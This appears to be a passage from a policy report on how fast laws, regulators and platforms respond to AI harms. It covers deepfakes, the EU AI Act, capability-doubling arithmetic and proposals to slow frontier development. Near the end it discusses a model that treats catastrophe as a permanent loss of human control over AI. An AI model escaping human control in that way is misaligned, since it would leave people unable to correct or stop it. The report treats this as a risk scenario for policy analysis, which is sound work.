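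Officials can also leave a power unused. Data protection authorities in the other EU countries enforced the same regulation as Italy's, but none of them blocked ChatGPT that spring. Italy's 120 days was therefore the fastest response among the 27 member states and is a poor guide to the typical one.

Private companies and publishers responded even faster. Five days after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, banned answers written with it. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions in February 2023 after receiving a large number of machine-written stories. ElevenLabs suspended the account behind the fake Biden call within days of the primary.

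A gatekeeper can act on its own judgement, but it still has to identify AI-made material. In 2023, Stack Overflow's managers decided that moderators were suspending too many innocent users and restricted what moderators could remove. Many moderators went on strike in protest.

### Intimate images and the AI Act

Legislatures took far longer to deal with fake sexual images. In late 2017, a Reddit user began posting pornographic videos in which he had used AI to add actresses' faces. A free program released in January 2018 let people with ordinary computer skills make their own, so that month is a reasonable availability date.

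| Response | Date | Months after January 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit bans the videos | February 2018 | 1 |
| Virginia extends its law on intimate images to faked ones | July 2019 | 18 |
| England and Wales make sharing them a specific offence | January 2024 | 72 |
| The US Take It Down Act makes publishing them a federal crime | May 2025 | 88 |
| The same Act's duty on platforms to remove them within 48 hours applies | May 2026 | 100 |
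| The EU's ban under the AI Act applies | 2 December 2026 | 107 |

Scotland is not in the table because it hardly needed a response. Its offence of sharing intimate photographs, in force since July 2017, already covered altered photographs. The equivalent law in England and Wales, passed in 2015, excluded images that were sexual only because they had been altered. The two laws passed about a year apart, but the difference in wording left victims in England and Wales without a specific offence for six more years.

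After Reddit banned AI-made intimate videos, they moved to other sites. The best-known of these closed in May 2025, shortly before the Take It Down Act became law, saying that a critical service provider had withdrawn. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people. Within weeks, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the social network X, which had built Grok into its service, restricted the feature. It is therefore hard to say when institutions responded effectively to AI-made intimate images, and they may not have done so yet.

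The EU's ban is part of a package of amendments that otherwise loosened the AI Act's timetable. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers later added a chapter on general-purpose models. The Act's strictest ordinary duties cover "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications, and were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The amendments took effect six days before that date, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

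*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) reports that duties for uses such as recruitment now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in already regulated products, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028. The first date is more than six and a half years after the proposal. Employers were using AI recruitment software before 2021, so the gap between first use and these duties is even longer, and its full length won't be known until the duties take effect. The delay was partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready.

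### The same starting point for older technologies

The self-published analysis concludes that regulators have responded to AI much faster than they did to earlier technologies. It counts 23 years from the first aeroplane flight to federal regulation in the United States, 58 years from the telephone patent to the creation of the FCC, and four years for nuclear power. Two of these periods start from an invention, a starting point that also made the cities' response to the jitneys look slow. Measuring from when small groups could use the technology changes the comparison.

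| Technology | From invention or first demonstration | From availability to small groups |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, United States | 23 years (1903 to 1926) | About 7 years, from the sale of surplus military aircraft after the First World War |
| Telephone, United States | 58 years (1876 to 1934) | About 16 years, from the expiry of Bell's main patents in 1893–94 to a federal law in 1910 |
| Nuclear power, United States | 4 years (1942 to 1946) | No window, because small groups never had access |
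| General-purpose AI models, EU | 8 years (2017 to 2025) | 32 months, from the release of ChatGPT |

The telephone figure also ends earlier because Congress put interstate telephone companies under an existing commission 24 years before it created the FCC. The AI row starts in 2017, when researchers published the design behind today's language models. AI is still faster than aircraft and telephones, but by a smaller margin.

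The 14 windows compared earlier in this report are a closer match. Half had a first response within 15 months and the rest waited at least 29, counting from availability and using the shorter end of each range. Reddit's ban (one month), Italy's order (four) and the robocall ruling (about 12) fall in the faster half, while the EU's duties for general-purpose models (32) fall in the slower half. The wait for federal law on intimate images resembles the waits in political advertising and stablecoins. AI therefore looks fairly ordinary in calendar time. But these AI cases are well known partly because somebody did respond, so they probably make the typical response look quicker than it is.

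### Counting the window in doublings

The jitneys of January 1916 were much the same Fords as in July 1914, so an ordinance drafted at the start of that period still suited the technology at the end. AI can change a great deal between a rule's first draft and its enforcement, and measuring the gap only in months misses this change.

One way to include AI's improvement is to count how many times its abilities double during a window. The research organisation METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would need for the task. Most of the tasks involve software.

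Suppose an effective response comes 24 months after a capability first appears in a frontier model, and a comparable open-weight model follows the frontier model by four months, which is near the shorter end of recent estimates. If the time horizon doubles every four months, then

window = 24 − 4 = 20 months

doublings = 20 ÷ 4 = 5

growth in task length = 2⁵ = 32

If a rule took effect 24 months after it was drafted, a rule written for models that could do one-hour tasks would take effect when models could do 32-hour tasks. The open-weight models that small groups use would have improved by the same factor if they stayed four months behind the frontier. The 24-month delay is an illustration and does not come from any study.

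The result is sensitive to the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 89 days for models released since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter horizon, set at an 80 percent success rate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Doublings in 20 months | Growth in task length |
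|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.1 | 9-fold |
| AISI | 4.2 months | 4.8 | 27-fold |
| Anthropic | About 4 months | 5 | 32-fold |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 6.8 | 115-fold |

Nobody can say with much confidence whether the horizon is still doubling at the same rate. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. It also says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that level by the spring of 2026.

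A longer horizon also does not mean proportionally more harm. A model that can work for 32 hours is no better than a one-hour model at cloning a voice for a fraudulent call, and a law against impersonation covers both. A rule that refers to a technical feature is more likely to become outdated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by letting it use more compute when it answers, and a training threshold does not count that compute.

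### Is the gap widening?

Bengio and colleagues, who wrote with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, report that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. This is a weaker claim than the strong form of the pacing problem, since it would be true even if legislatures were getting faster. They also report that some problems have eased because several governments have begun to require safety information and incident reports from developers, though these measures are too new to judge.

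*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of European experts on AI policy. Of the 22 who answered the first round, 81 percent thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, and nobody thought it unlikely. But 203 people were invited, and only two of the 22 worked in industry. The answers are also forecasts, so they don't show whether governments have kept up so far.

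One respondent objected that the idea of law lagging behind innovation is "not universally true", because European laws such as the data protection regulation do not depend on a particular technology. In the second round, the experts ranked money and staff for enforcement as the most important condition for keeping the AI Act up to date, above the Act's technology-neutral definition of AI. Some also complained that regulators had failed to enforce existing data protection law against ChatGPT, which suggests that part of the gap comes from a lack of enforcement.

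In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the more theoretical argument that AI could soon do so much research that a century of technological progress would fit into a decade. People and institutions would not speed up to match. For example, America's drug regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of its advisory meetings, which may be why the meeting on the first Covid-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results. If technology moved ten times as fast, it would change as much in those 15 days as it now does in 150, and as much during a two-year rulemaking as it now does in 20 years.

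The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on an acceleration that has not yet happened on anything like that scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse also accept that AI advisers might help officials decide faster, although people would still have to make the decisions. Their argument is a reason to expect a widening gap, but it is not evidence that one has already opened.

The self-published analysis offers the only direct comparison of growth rates. It reports that the share of American businesses using AI rose 8.4-fold, from 5.2 percent in January 2023 to 43.8 percent in September 2025, while the number of binding rules grew 2.4-fold. This comparison is weak because one broad law can cover more than 50 narrow ones do. The share of businesses also cannot exceed 100 percent, so it can grow at most another 2.3-fold. If the number of rules grew 2.4-fold again, rules would appear to be catching up, even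 if they worked no better than before.

The evidence that institutions are responding faster is stronger for first responses than for effective ones. In the analysis, regulatory events averaged 0.15 a month before ChatGPT and one a month afterwards, and regulators and gatekeepers acted on several AI uses within weeks or months. But the slow cases show that comprehensive rules still take years.

Institutions can respond faster and still face the same gap in capability. A 35-month window contained five doublings when the horizon was doubling every seven months, but at one doubling every four months, a 20-month window contains as many. Institutions would have to shorten their windows by more than 40 percent to avoid falling further behind on this measure. No one has collected enough comparable windows to tell whether they have.

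### How to measure governance lag

Better records would help settle the question. Liu proposes measures for "embodied AI", which means robots and other machines controlled by AI, but most of them would suit other uses as well. They cover three delays:

- **Observational lag** is the time until officials can reliably see where companies are using the technology and what it changes.
- **Institutional lag** is the time between a confirmed sign of a problem and a substantive response.
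- **Distributive lag** is the time between a measurable effect on wages, hours or jobs and the arrival of help for the people affected.

Liu counts a response as substantive if it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, starts a funded programme or delivers material support. Public statements and early consultations do not count. By this test, Italy's order ended the institutional lag for one part of the problem, while China's draft rules and the EU's political agreement of December 2023 did not. Using the test would remove much of the confusion about how long institutions took to respond to ChatGPT.

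A standard that counts opening a review as a response is still easier to meet than this report's standard for an effective response, because a review need not change what anyone does. Fast responses can also hide poor coverage. A regulator might act within a month on every problem it hears about but hear about only a tenth of them, so Liu recommends reporting both the delays and the share of uses that officials can see.

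Liu says the gap for embodied AI is widening, but concedes that there is still little data on the spread of robots run by general AI models. The proposal is therefore a plan for collecting evidence, and nobody has yet applied it across many cases.

### Slowing the technology

Most proposals for closing a window try to speed up the institutions. In 2026, several people argued for slowing AI development instead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slower gains in capability could buy a year or two for safety research and testing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out four options. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, summarises them:

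- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, with all compute serving customers
- a requirement that companies spend, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute on customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish
- a rule that companies may use only older models, perhaps nine months behind their best, to carry out AI research
- a limit on the risk of catastrophe that each company may create, such as 1 percent a month, with outside assessors to judge it.

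Gan, an economist, studied whether a government could promise to limit both risk and delay. Too long a delay would let a rival country catch up. The AI Futures Project thinks this would take about a year if the leader stopped. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost everything. This period lasts 18 months at full speed, so a one-year delay would extend it to 30 months.

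In Gan's main scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. Each halving would take 2.9 months even if the company used all its compute for safety, for a total of about 17 of the 30 months available. The two promises are therefore compatible only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

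Under one policy, a company first works only on safety, then develops its models on the original schedule while using its growing supply of compute to continue the safety work. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this policy to meet both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. These numbers are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements about the danger and are not forecasts from data.

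The catastrophe in Gan's model is a permanent loss of human control over AI, not misuse by small groups. But a slowdown would also reduce how much models improve during the window. If the time horizon doubled every eight months instead of every four, it would double 2.5 times in a 20-month window, growing about sixfold instead of 32-fold.

The benefit would be smaller if only the leading companies slowed down, because that would not delay the spread of capabilities they had already demonstrated. Open-weight developers who kept their old pace would also catch up, which would shrink the adaptation buffer for new capabilities. With no buffer, the window in the example would grow to 24 months, or three doublings at the slower pace. That is still fewer than five, but once the open-weight developers had caught up, they could set the pace.
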